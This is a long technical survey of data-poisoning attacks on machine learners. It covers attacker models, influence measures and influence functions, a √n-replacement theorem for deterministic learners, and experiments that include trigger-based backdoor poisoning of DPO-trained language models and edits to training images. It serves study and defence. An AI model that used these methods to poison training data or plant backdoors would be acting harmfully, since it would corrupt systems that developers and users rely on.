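# Poisoning Attacks on Learning Algorithms: How Altered Training Examples Shift What a Learner Produces

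## What is a poisoning attack, and how is its strength measured?

In a poisoning attack, an attacker changes some of a machine-learning system's training examples so that the unaltered training procedure produces a model, or a single prediction, that suits the attacker. This is possible wherever outsiders can write to a source of training data. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. A marketing campaign could plant posts in the shopping forums on which a language model trains, so that the model links one product with good experiences. A loan applicant could alter a bank's training data so that the bank approves his loan.

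Poisoning alters the data a model is trained on, unlike evasion, the other well-known attack on trained models. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses "evasion" for an attack that perturbs an input at test time, after training has ended. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by deleting links from a message until it gets through, which leaves the filter unchanged. A spammer who instead poisons the filter, by getting forged messages into its training data, can afterwards send the original message with every link in place.

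### Learners and what they produce

The theory treats a learner, meaning the whole training procedure, as a function that takes a training set of n examples and returns a model. Most of the theory addresses classification, where an example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, and the model assigns a label to every possible input. The n clean examples are usually assumed to be independent draws from one distribution D. The model's error is then the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from D.

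Suppose a toy spam filter looks only at the number of links in a message. Every rule in its class has the form "call a message spam if it has at least t links", where t is the cutoff. The true cutoff is 6, and the training set has three legitimate messages, with 1, 2 and 3 links, and three spam messages, with 9, 12 and 14. The learner picks the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If a range of cutoffs ties, it picks the middle of the range. Here that is the midpoint between 3 and 9, so the learner returns a cutoff of 6.

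This learner is deterministic, meaning that the same training set always gives the same model. A randomised learner also uses random bits drawn during training. For example, a crude one would pick one of the six messages at random and give its label to every future message. On this training set, the probability that it would label all future messages spam is 1/2.

Either kind of learner has an output distribution, meaning the probability of each model or prediction it might produce, taken over the random draw of the data and the learner's own random bits. Even a deterministic learner has one, because its data are random. The standard definition of successful learning, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, sets a requirement on this distribution. Under this definition, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a model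 with error at most ε, whatever the data distribution D and whichever rule in the class is the true one.

### Four ways to alter a training set

An attacker can add, remove, replace or relabel a training example. In the toy filter, one change of any of these kinds is enough to let through a spam message with 7 links, which the clean filter would have stopped.

| Alteration | Legitimate | Spam | n | Cutoff | Message with 7 links |
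|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 9, 12, 14 | 6 | 6 | Blocked |
| Add a "legitimate" message with 8 links | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 9, 12, 14 | 7 | 8.5 | Passes |
| Remove the spam message with 9 links | 1, 2, 3 | 12, 14 | 5 | 7.5 | Passes |
| Replace it by a legitimate message with 5 links | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 12, 14 | 6 | 8.5 | Passes |
| Relabel it as legitimate | 1, 2, 3, 9 | 12, 14 | 6 | 10.5 | Passes |

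*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) treats adding and removing examples as separate noise models and measures the attacker's budget differently in each. Given n clean examples and a budget η, an attacker who adds examples may add ηn/(1 − η), which makes the additions a fraction η of the enlarged set. For example, with 90 clean examples and η = 0.1, the attacker may add 10. An attacker who removes examples may remove ηn.

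Most of the theory concerns replacement, which swaps one example for another, so the size n of the training set stays the same. The budget is the number k of examples that the attacker may alter, or the fraction η = k/n. The natural distance between two training sets of equal size is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. An attacker with budget k can therefore turn a training set S into any set S′ within Hamming distance k of S. Relabelling is the special case in which only the labels change. In the table, the replaced set and the relabelled set are each at Hamming distance 1 from the clean set. The distance is undefined for the sets of five and seven messages because they differ in size from the clean set.

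### What the attacker knows

Two attackers with the same budget can differ greatly in what they know, and the theory keeps several kinds of knowledge apart.

Attackers differ first in when they act. An oblivious attacker alters the distribution D before anyone draws the sample, while an adaptive attacker alters the sample after seeing it. In the toy filter, the adaptive attacker sees that the spam message with 9 links is at the edge of the gap and removes it. An oblivious attacker can make such messages rarer but does not know which one will end up at the edge. Blanc and colleagues describe the difference as one of logical order. A learner is safe against oblivious attackers if, for every permitted distribution, it succeeds on most samples. It is safe against adaptive attackers if, for most samples, it succeeds under every permitted alteration. Some attackers fall between the two and alter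 examples as they arrive, knowing the past ones but not those still to come.

Definitions of the attacker's budget differ in whether the number of altered examples, k, is fixed. Suppose that every clean example is a 0 and η is one tenth. An adaptive attacker with a fixed budget can put at most one 1 into a sample of ten, but an oblivious attacker who shifts the distribution so that each draw is a 1 with probability one tenth will sometimes produce two or three. To keep the adaptive attacker at least as strong as the oblivious one, many papers draw k for each sample from a binomial distribution with n trials and probability η.

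The attacker may also know the test point on which the learner is to fail. This is the chosen-target attack; the papers call it instance-targeted poisoning. For a deterministic learner L, Hanneke and colleagues measure the damage by the adversarial risk

Pr over S and (x, y) [ some S′ within Hamming distance ηn of S gives L(S′)(x) ≠ y ].

The altered set S′ can differ for each test point, which makes this measure stricter than ordinary error under attack, where the same altered set must be used for all test points. In the toy filter, replacing the 9-link spam message with a 5-link legitimate one lets a 7-link spam message through. Replacing the 3-link legitimate message with a 6-link spam message instead lowers the cutoff to 4, so the filter blocks a legitimate message with 5 links. Both test messages count as vulnerable at k = 1, although no single replacement makes the filter misclassify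 both.

If the learner is randomised, it matters whether the attacker sees its random bits before altering the data. The randomness is called public if the attacker sees them and private otherwise. The learner described earlier copies the label of one randomly picked message. If its randomness is private, an attacker who can replace one message replaces a spam message with a legitimate one, raising a given message's chance of passing from 1/2 to 2/3. If the randomness is public, the attacker knows which message the learner will pick and replaces it with a legitimate one if it is spam, so the given message is certain to pass.

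Finally, under some attack models, the altered examples must have correct labels. In these clean-label examples, the attacker chooses the input but must give it the right label. The replacement in the table is clean-label, because a message with 5 links is legitimate under the true rule, whereas the added message with 8 links has a false label. Someone who checked every label in the training set would find nothing wrong with the replacement. This restriction does not greatly weaken the attacker, since Mahloujifar and colleagues construct their attack on arbitrary deterministic learners entirely from correctly labelled replacements.

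### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want the model to do badly on ordinary inputs in general, or to make an error on one particular input. In the second case, the attacker may not care about the model's other behaviour, or may prefer to leave it intact so that nobody notices the attack. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues developed both kinds of attack against a real spam filter, SpamBayes, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. One attack aims to make the filter useless to its owner, while a focused attack aims to stop the victim from receiving particular messages, such as a bid from the attacker's competitor.

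A backdoor is behaviour learnt in training that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a language model has a backdoor if it writes sound code except when the request contains a certain phrase. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data and later, at test time, puts the trigger into the input. Hanneke and colleagues list further variants, in which the attacker wants training to produce one specific model, wants a specific wrong label on the test point, or knows only the group of inputs from which the test point will come.

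Many theorems are stated for a fixed bad event, which is any property of the trained model that the attacker wants, such as "the error exceeds ε" or "the model lets this message through". These theorems apply regardless of the attacker's exact aim.

### How to express the strength of an attack

Once a bad event is fixed, the strength of an attack is measured by its budget and by how much it raises the probability of that event within that budget. For a deterministic learner, the probability under attack is the chance, over the clean sample S, that some S′ within Hamming distance k of S leads to the bad event. For a randomised learner with private bits, the attacker chooses S′ before the bits are drawn, so the probability under attack is computed by finding, for each S, the S′ that makes the bad event most likely over the bits, and then averaging that probability over S. With public bits,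 the attacker may choose a different S′ for each outcome of the bits.

To bound the change in probability of all bad events at once, one can use the total variation distance between two output distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Equivalently, it is the smallest probability that the two outputs differ, over all ways of generating them jointly. For the label-copying learner, relabelling one of the six messages in this training set produces a total variation distance of 1/6. The probability of "spam" drops from 3/6 to 2/6, and if the learner makes the same random pick on both sets, its outputs differ only when it picks the altered message.

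Defenders can use the same quantities to certify a prediction. A certificate is a number of altered examples up to which a given prediction is proven not to change. In the toy filter, the message with 7 links has a certificate of 0, since one replacement changes its prediction. A message with 20 links has a certificate of 1. After any single replacement, at least two of the original spam messages remain, so a cutoff above 20 would make at least two mistakes, while a cutoff of 6 makes at most one. Replacing two spam messages with forged legitimate messages that have 30 links each does change the prediction. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For example, a learner that ignores its data and passes every message has the largest possible certificate on each one, but it catches no spam.

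### Yardsticks for the clean problem

The harm an attack does depends on how well the learner could have done without it. The clean problem is realizable if some rule in the learner's class fits the clean data without error, as the cutoff of six does in the example. Agnostic learning does not assume that such a rule exists. Suppose that 5 per cent of all mail consists of legitimate newsletters with a dozen links each, that the cutoff of six classifies all other mail correctly, and that no other cutoff does better. Then OPT, the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves on clean data, is 0.05. If the learner's model errs on 8 per cent of clean mail, its excess error, the amount above OPT, is 0.03.

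The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have d = 1 because a cutoff can give one message either label, but if two messages have 4 and 8 links, no cutoff labels the first spam and the second legitimate. Rules of the form "spam if the number of links lies between a and b" have d = 2 because, given three messages with different numbers of links, no such rule labels the ones with the fewest and most links spam and the middle one legitimate.

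### From noisy data to deliberate attack

The formal study of altered training data began as a study of noise. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) extended the model of learning he had proposed a year earlier to data with errors. In what became known as malicious noise, each example is clean with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an adversary supplies any input and label it likes. The examples the adversary controls are chosen at random. For the toy filter with η = 1/6, this amounts to rolling a die for each message and giving the adversary those that roll a six, so the adversary could not choose to get the message with 9 links.

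In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (journal version 1993), Kearns and Li gave this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true rule, the distributions and the learner's internal state, but not of the learner's future coin flips. They were thinking of a teacher who is occasionally wrong and transmission equipment that fails in bursts, much more than of security. They assumed the worst about the errors because any milder assumption seemed hard to justify. They also noted that one could strengthen the adversary by letting it change a fixed fraction of the sample in any way.

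*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) models that stronger adversary. In nasty noise, which is the adaptive replacement attack described above, the attacker sees the whole sample, knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner, and chooses which examples to replace. The attacker can therefore delete the most informative clean examples, which is not possible under malicious noise. The paper also defines a weaker version, nasty classification noise, in which the attacker may change only labels.

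In agnostic noise the attacker also changes only labels, but it must choose in advance a labelling that disagrees with the true rule on at most a fraction η of the distribution. The learner then receives random examples with those labels. With η = 0.05, an attacker could mark all newsletters as spam if they make up at most 5% of emails. The term "agnostic" also describes learning without assuming that a perfect rule exists, because the mathematics is nearly the same whether labels depart from the class of rules naturally or through tampering. Blanc (2026) notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that some papers measure a model's error against the true rule and others against the corrupted labels, which matters when comparing error rates. For models that always give the same input the same label, the best achievable error is higher by the first measure than by the second.

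| Noise model | Who picks the affected examples | What can change | When the attacker acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Chance | Input and label | As the examples arrive |
| Nasty | The attacker | Input and label | After seeing the sample |
| Nasty classification | The attacker | Label only | After seeing the sample |
| Agnostic | The attacker, by type of input | Label only | Before the sample exists |

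All four are adversarial. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts them with benign noise, which no attacker controls. In random classification noise, for example, each label flips independently with some probability below one half. Statistics had an adversarial model well before Valiant. In Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, a fraction η of the data comes from an arbitrary second distribution, which corresponds in this report's terms to an oblivious attacker who adds examples.

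The adversary was a device for worst-case analysis until learning systems were used in spam filtering and intrusion detection, where they faced actual opponents. In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks on such systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Their taxonomy separates causative attacks, which alter the training process, from exploratory ones, which exploit a finished model. It also separates targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones, and attacks that get hostile input accepted from attacks that get harmless input rejected. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) uses the same division and classifies poisoning as causative. A chosen-target attack is both causative and targeted under this taxonomy.

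## How much can one altered example change a trained model?

In the toy filter, relabelling one message out of six moved the cutoff from 6 to 10.5. A single example usually matters less among thousands, but how much less depends on which training sets are considered. Three measures of this effect cover different training sets, and a learner can look safe by one and fragile by another. Worst-case sensitivity is the largest change that one replacement can cause in any training set. The influence of a position is the probability, over random training sets, that changing the entry at that position changes the outcome. The influence function estimates the effect of a replacement in the learner's actual training set.

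### Worst-case sensitivity

The simplest learners return a single number, such as the mean or median of their training data. If the data are 101 numbers between 0 and 1, replacing one of them changes the sum by at most 1, so the mean moves by at most 1/101, whatever the other 100 are. The median, which is the 51st number in sorted order, can move across the whole range. If 51 of the numbers are 1 and the other 50 are 0, the median is 1, and replacing a single 1 with a 0 changes it to 0.

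Statisticians still consider the median more robust than the mean, because if the numbers can be any size, one forged value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes but can move the median no further than the next number in the sorted list. For 101 numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, that next number is on average only 1/102 away. One forged value can move the median far only when there is a large gap next to it, as in the set of zeros and ones.

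Worst-case sensitivity can therefore overstate the danger on ordinary data. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, propose an average instead: the largest change that an attacker with budget k can cause in a given sample, averaged over random clean samples. For n draws from a bell curve, one replacement typically moves the median by an amount of order 1/n, far less than its ordinary sampling error of order 1/√n. They also prove that accuracy has a price. Suppose an estimator of the mean of a Gaussian in p dimensions is as accurate as possible, up to a constant factor. Then, for large n and some value of the true mean, k replacements can move it by at least the order of

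k/n + √(kp)/n.

With a single replacement and p = 10,000, the second term is a hundred times the first. The second term remains even if the replacements are fresh draws from the clean distribution, because an accurate estimator's output has to depend on its data.

For a deterministic learner with a yes-or-no output, such as whether a given message gets through, worst-case sensitivity is nearly useless. Unless the learner ignores its data, some training set produces a yes and another produces a no. Replacing the first set's examples with the second's, one at a time, must flip the answer at some step, so there is always a training set where a single replacement changes the output. A randomised learner can have lower worst-case sensitivity. For example, replacing one of n training examples changes the label-copying learner's output probabilities by at most 1/n, whatever the training set.

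### The influence of a position

A more useful question about a yes-or-no rule is how often a single entry decides the answer. Suppose the rule turns n fair random bits into a yes or a no. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) calls position i pivotal for a string of bits if flipping bit i changes the result. The influence of position i is the probability that it is pivotal.

In a majority vote among 101 independent, fair random bits, flipping one bit changes the result exactly when the other 100 split evenly. The probability of this, called the bit's influence, is the number of ways to choose 50 positions out of 100, divided by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 0.08. For a large number of bits n, the influence is close to √(2/(πn)), so it shrinks only as fast as 1/√n. A rule that copies the first bit gives that bit influence 1 and every other bit influence 0. Both rules have the same worst-case sensitivity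 and produce a yes half the time, but an attacker who controls the first bit can raise the chance of a yes from 0.50 to 0.54 under majority and to 1 under copying.

In poisoning, the training examples take the place of the bits, and a yes means that the bad event happens. The attacker can usually choose which example to change. Someone who sees all 101 bits can reverse a 51 to 50 vote against by flipping any of the 51 opposing bits, but can't reverse a wider margin with one flip. This attacker, again changing a single bit, gets a yes with probability 0.58.

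The total influence is the sum of the influences of all positions, and it equals the expected number of pivotal positions. For majority on 101 bits it is about 8. The 51 bits in the majority are pivotal in the 16 per cent of cases where the vote is 51 to 50, and no bit is pivotal in the rest. *Approximating the Influence of a monotone Boolean function in O(√n) query complexity* (2011) gives upper and lower bounds on the total influence. If turning a 0 into a 1 can never turn a yes into a no, the total influence on n bits is at most of order √n, which majority attains. For any rule, it is at least four times the probability of a yes times the probability of a no. When yes and no are equally likely, this lower bound is 1, so on 101 bits at least one position must have an influence of 1/101 or more.

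### The influence function

Both measures treat the learner as a black box. When training minimises a smooth loss, calculus gives an estimate of how much one altered example changes a particular model. Cook and other statisticians applied this estimate to small linear models in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

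Let L(z, θ) be the loss that a model with parameters θ suffers on example z, and let R(θ) be the average loss over the training set. The learner returns the parameters θ̂ that minimise R. To replace z by z′, shift weight gradually from one to the other, so that the learner minimises

R(θ) + ε [L(z′, θ) − L(z, θ)].

At ε = 0 this is the original problem, and at ε = 1/n the replacement is complete. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes in every parameter, is zero. If the minimum has moved from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, then

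∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε [∇L(z′, θ̂ + Δ) − ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ)] = 0.

For small Δ the first term is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, which is just HΔ, since ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at θ̂, and it describes how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. Inside the brackets one can ignore Δ, because its effect there is a product of two small quantities. Solving for Δ and setting ε = 1/n gives

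Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)].

The factor 1/n means that changing one example has less effect when the training set is larger. The gradients are large for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples have a large effect. The inverse of H magnifies the change in directions where the other examples leave the loss almost flat. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the loss at a test point gives the approximate change in loss at that point, with no need to retrain.

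We can check the estimate on a model with one parameter. Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery time as θ minutes per kilometre and has four records: 1 km in 1 minute, 1 km in 3 minutes, and two trips of 2 km in 4 minutes. With loss ½(y − θx)² for a trip of x km in y minutes, the best fit is θ̂ = Σxy/Σx² = 20/10 = 2. The gradient on one record is −x(y − θx), and H is the average of x², which is 2.5. If we replace the 3-minute record with 1 km in 8 minutes, the gradient on that record goes from −1 to −6, so Δ ≈ −(1/4)(1/2.5)(−5) = 0.5. Refitting gives θ̂ = 25/10 = 2.5, which matches the estimated change exactly.

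The match is exact because x stayed the same, so H did too. If the new record is instead 3 km in 1 minute, the record's gradient goes from −1 to 15 and the estimate is Δ ≈ −1.6. Refitting gives 20/18, about 1.11, so the true change is only −0.89. The estimate is too large because the formula leaves out the curvature added by the longer trip. With a hundred copies of each original record and the same single replacement, the estimate is −0.0160 and the true change is −0.0159.

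### Where the estimate fails

Even in this simple model, the formula can be far off when several examples change at once. Suppose the firm has ten records of 1 km in 1 minute and two of 10 km in 30 minutes, so that θ̂ is about 2.90. Replacing one of the long trips with another record of 1 km in 1 minute lowers θ̂ by 0.10, while the formula predicts 0.05. Replacing both lowers it by 1.90, to exactly 1, but the two separate predictions add up to only 0.11. The formula misses this because one remaining long trip is enough to keep θ̂ near its original value. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that at scale, too, influence functions often underestimate the effect of removing sets of examples when a model has about as many parameters as examples or more, even for logistic regression.

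The derivation also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training reaches that point. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption, because their loss has many valleys, H can have directions of negative curvature, and training usually stops before the bottom of a valley. A changed example might also send training into a different valley, which no calculation around the old parameters can predict.

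Koh and Liang found that, for logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing single examples closely matched the results of retraining. For a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, they added a constant to the curvature matrix H to make it invertible, and predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) reviews research on how fragile the estimates become in deep networks, and current work mostly uses modified versions of the method.

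### Image classifiers

Koh and Liang also used the influence function to alter training images. Their classifier, trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, correctly labelled 591 of 600 test images. For each of those 591, they looked for imperceptible edits to the training set that would make the classifier mislabel that image. Editing one training image was enough for 57 per cent of them, two images for 77 per cent, and ten for all but one. In another trial, one edited image changed the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog.

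The result is striking because one image in 1,800 is less than 0.06 per cent of the data, but the setting favoured the attacker. Only the network's last layer was trained, which made the problem equivalent to logistic regression, where the estimate works well. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training examples.

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, tested a less favourable setting. They trained a small network on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, then edited 100 of the images (0.2 per cent) and repeated the last of ten passes through the data. They ran 2,000 trials, covering every choice of target class for each of 200 test images. The probability of the target class rose in every trial, and the share of trials in which it was the top prediction rose from 10 to 37 per cent. The starting share was 10 per cent because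 one of the ten targets for each image was the class that the clean model already predicted.

Random noise of the same size had little effect, so the direction of the edits mattered. Inserting 100 wrongly labelled copies of the test image was more effective overall, though the edits nearly matched it in some trials. Edits computed for one type of network sometimes worked on another, but weakly and unevenly. The effect faded when retraining lasted longer, so the main result is weaker evidence about attackers who must alter the data before training begins.

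### Language models

The same method had much less effect on language models. Rosser and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30,000 examples of a cipher that shifts each letter by a stated number of places, then altered 100 of them. The altered model gave somewhat more probability to the wrong shift they had targeted, but it stayed confident where the clean model had been. The attack worked best on shifts that the model already tended to confuse. The alterations changed the model's internal representation of the text, so someone who could only write training documents could not make them.

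A second experiment did change the words, using a model with 8 million parameters trained on 2.12 million short children's stories. The aim was to make the model write one animal's name where another belonged. Editing 100 of the last 64,000 stories raised the targeted animal's probability more than that of eight others, a difference unlikely to be chance, but the top-ranked word changed at only about 0.1 per cent of positions. Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence the effects of such edits would survive a full training run. Their models were tiny by current standards, and influence estimates would be less precise at larger scale, making the attack harder still.

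Choosing the right examples can matter more than finely adjusting them. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The attacker switches which answer is marked as better in some of the 42,537 pairs and, in the backdoor version, also adds a trigger to the prompt. The study compared picking these pairs at random with picking them by a score from a cleanly trained model. The score is a rough substitute for influence that takes little computation and does not involve H. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B (2023), the ratings after five passes through the data were as follows.

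| Pairs altered | Picked at random | Picked by score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, about 212 well-chosen pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones. The factor of eight is rough. The random attack scored lower at 5 per cent than at 4, so the ratings are noisy, and on a second measure of harm the 212 pairs fell somewhat short of the 1,700. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more pairs and choosing them by score helped less. Altering 25 per cent of the pairs, picked by score, had the same effect as altering 50 per cent picked at random.

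The highest-scoring pairs also differed from model to model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22 per cent of the pairs in their top 0.5 per cent, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who can study only a substitute for the real model may therefore pick the wrong examples.

### From one change to many

If a learner's worst-case sensitivity is s, meaning that replacing any one example moves its output by at most s, then replacing k examples moves the output by at most ks, because each replacement adds at most s. For example, replacing k of n numbers between 0 and 1 with others in that range moves their mean by at most k/n.

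The influences of single positions give no such guarantee. Their sum is an upper bound on the chance that some example is pivotal, but for a rule that is equally likely to produce a yes or a no, the sum is at least 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

Replacements that each have a small effect can have a large effect together. The toy filter still blocks a message with 20 links after any single replacement, but it can let the message through after two. Once one example has been replaced, the training set is no longer a random draw, so an average over random draws no longer describes it.

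Mathematicians therefore define influence for whole sets of positions. *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions* (2014), following Ben-Or and Linial, considers the probability that whoever controls a set of bits can make the function output yes after the other bits are set at random. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) extends the idea to positions that, like training examples, can take more than two values. An attacker who sees the data first can also choose which positions to control. Against a deterministic learner, replacing about √n examples chosen this way is enough to make any bad event likely, unless the event was very rare to begin with.

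## How few replacements can spoil any deterministic training procedure?

An attacker can make an occasional failure of a deterministic learner nearly certain by replacing on the order of √n of its n training examples, up to a logarithmic factor, with other correctly labeled examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved this for every failure whose probability on clean data is at least 1/poly(n), which means that the probability shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the training set grows.

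The theorem assumes nothing about how the learner works, so it covers a neural network trained with a fixed random seed as well as the toy filter. It relies on the variation between independently drawn samples, which is large enough that almost every training set is only a few multiples of √n replacements away from an unlucky one.

### Concentration of measure

That property is an instance of concentration of measure. A quantity that depends on many independent draws, but only a little on each, is almost always close to its average. According to *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024), Vitali Milman popularised the idea in the 1970s. Michel Talagrand later studied it systematically for product spaces, which model sequences of independent draws, in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (1995).

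The proof below uses a version called McDiarmid's inequality. Let f be a number computed from n independent draws, and suppose that replacing any one draw changes f by at most 1. Write E f for its average. Then, for every t ≥ 0,

Pr[f ≤ E f − t] ≤ e^(−2t²/n) and Pr[f ≥ E f + t] ≤ e^(−2t²/n).

So f rarely strays from its average by more than a few multiples of √n, even if it can take values from 0 to n. Zhao's *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics* gives the example of a collector who draws n coupons at random from n kinds. Let f be the number of kinds never drawn. Changing one coupon changes f by at most 1. With 10,000 coupons, the average of f is about 3,679, and by the inequality, f is within 163 of that average with probability at least 99 per cent.

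To see why the inequality holds, reveal the draws one at a time and keep track of the expected value of f given the draws so far. This running value starts at E f and ends at f. Each new draw moves it by an amount that averages zero and lies in an interval of length at most 1, so the running value behaves like a random walk of n small steps, most of which cancel. For a single step X, a result called Hoeffding's lemma gives E[e^(uX)] ≤ e^(u²/8) for any number u. Combining the n steps gives

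E[e^(u(f − E f))] ≤ e^(u²n/8).

For positive u, the quantity inside the expectation on the left is at least e^(ut) whenever f exceeds its average by t or more. The probability that f does so is therefore at most e^(u²n/8 − ut), which equals e^(−2t²/n) when u = 4t/n. The same argument applied to −f gives the same bound on the probability that f falls below its average by t or more.

### The proof

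For a fixed learner, true rule and bad event, let A be the set of all correctly labelled training sets from which the learner produces the bad event. Because the learner is deterministic, each training set either always produces the bad event or never does. A clean training set falls in A with probability ε, and the attacker wants to raise the probability of the bad event to 1 − δ.

For a training set S, let f(S) be the Hamming distance from S to the nearest member of A. An attacker with budget k can cause the bad event exactly when f(S) ≤ k. Replacing one example changes f(S) by at most 1. For example, if S is seven replacements away from A, a set that differs from S in one example is at most eight away, because the attacker could undo that difference and then make the seven replacements. By the same reasoning, it is at least six away. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to f for any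 A.

The first application shows that the average distance to A is small. The distance is 0 exactly when S is already in A, which has probability ε, and a distance of 0 lies E f below the average. Setting t = E f in the first half of the inequality gives

ε = Pr[f ≤ E f − E f] ≤ e^(−2(E f)²/n), and so E f ≤ √(n ln(1/ε)/2).

In other words, a set that was far from most training sets would have to be extremely improbable.

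The second application shows that few training sets are much further away than average. Setting t = √(n ln(1/δ)/2) in the second half makes the right-hand side equal to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, S lies within

b = √(n/2) · (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/δ))

replacements of A.

If some member of A lies within distance b of the training set, the attacker replaces the training set with that member, and otherwise leaves the data alone. All the labels are correct because A contains only correctly labelled sets.

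Mahloujifar and colleagues derive a budget of √(n(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))) from an inequality of Talagrand's. It equals b when ε = δ and is otherwise larger, by a factor of at most √2. They also consider an attacker whose budget is limited only on average. This attacker always changes the training set to the nearest one in A, so the bad event always occurs. The first step of the proof shows that the average number of replacements is at most √(n ln(1/ε)/2).

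*Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) illustrates the result with strings of bits, taking A to be the strings with exactly as many ones as zeros. For 10,000 fair bits, fewer than one string in a hundred is in A. But the number of ones is usually close to 5,000, so 99 per cent of all strings can be balanced by flipping at most 129 bits.

### The size of the budget

Suppose a bad event happens for one clean training set in a hundred, and the attacker wants it to happen for 99 in a hundred. Then ε = δ = 0.01 and √ln(100) is about 2.146. For n = 10,000, the budget is 70.7 × 4.292 ≈ 303.5, so 304 replacements, about 3 per cent of the data, are enough. For n = 1,000,000, the budget is about 3,035, or 0.3 per cent. A hundred times as much data raises the number of replacements only tenfold, so the share the attacker has to control falls as the training set grows.

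Rarer events require only slightly more replacements, because the number depends on ε only through the square root of a logarithm. The table shows how many replacements are enough to raise an event's probability to 99 per cent.

| Probability on clean data | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 211 | 2,107 |
| 1 in 100 | 304 | 3,035 |
| 1 in a million | 415 | 4,146 |
| 1 in a trillion | 524 | 5,235 |
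| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,225 | 12,248 |

The formula cannot be improved by much if it has to hold for every learner. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, state that a distance of order √(n ln(1/(εδ))) is the best possible. For example, suppose that half of all messages have an attachment, and that a filter trained on 10,000 messages goes wrong exactly when at least 5,116 of them have one. About 1 per cent of clean training sets meet this condition. Each replacement can add at most one message with an attachment, so raising the probability of failure to 99 per cent takes 232 replacements, not far below the 304 that the formula gives.

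Thresholds are also the hardest case for the attacker when the data are strings of fair bits. Zhao explains this with a theorem Harper proved in 1966. A ball is the set of all strings within some distance of a fixed string. If A is at least as large as a ball, then at least as many strings lie within t flips of A as within t flips of the ball. A ball around the string of all ones consists of the strings whose number of ones reaches a threshold.

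Many learners can be spoiled with far fewer replacements than the formula gives. For Koh and Liang's 1,800 training images and ε = δ = 0.01, it gives 129 replacements, but one or two edited images were usually enough. The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of replacements an attacker needs, not an estimate of how many a particular learner would withstand.

### A learner's confidence

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the theorem to the two usual guarantees in learning theory. One is a learner's confidence, the probability that its model has an error below some threshold. Suppose a learner produces a model with an error below 5 per cent from 99 of every 100 clean training sets of 10,000 examples. By replacing 304 examples with other correctly labelled ones, an attacker can reduce that to one in every 100.

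How much harm this does depends on the threshold. If the learner's error is usually about 4 per cent, the attack might push it only slightly above 5. An error above 20 per cent is a separate bad event, and if its probability is exponentially small in n, the theorem does not show that an attacker can cause it with few replacements. The result is therefore compatible with defences that keep a model's overall error low when part of the data is poisoned. Etesami and colleagues make the same distinction between their attacks, which raise the probability of a yes-or-no property, and those defences, which limit the size of the error.

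### The error on one test point

The second guarantee concerds a single test point, where the attack can do more damage. Suppose two learners both have an average error of 1 per cent, but the first gets the same 1 per cent of inputs wrong whatever its training set, while the second gets each input wrong on 1 per cent of training sets. An attacker who knows the test point can raise the second learner's chance of error on it from 1 to 99 per cent, whichever input it is, by replacing at most 304 of 10,000 training examples. The theorem does not guarantee any increase in the first learner's error on the 99 per cent of inputs it always gets right.

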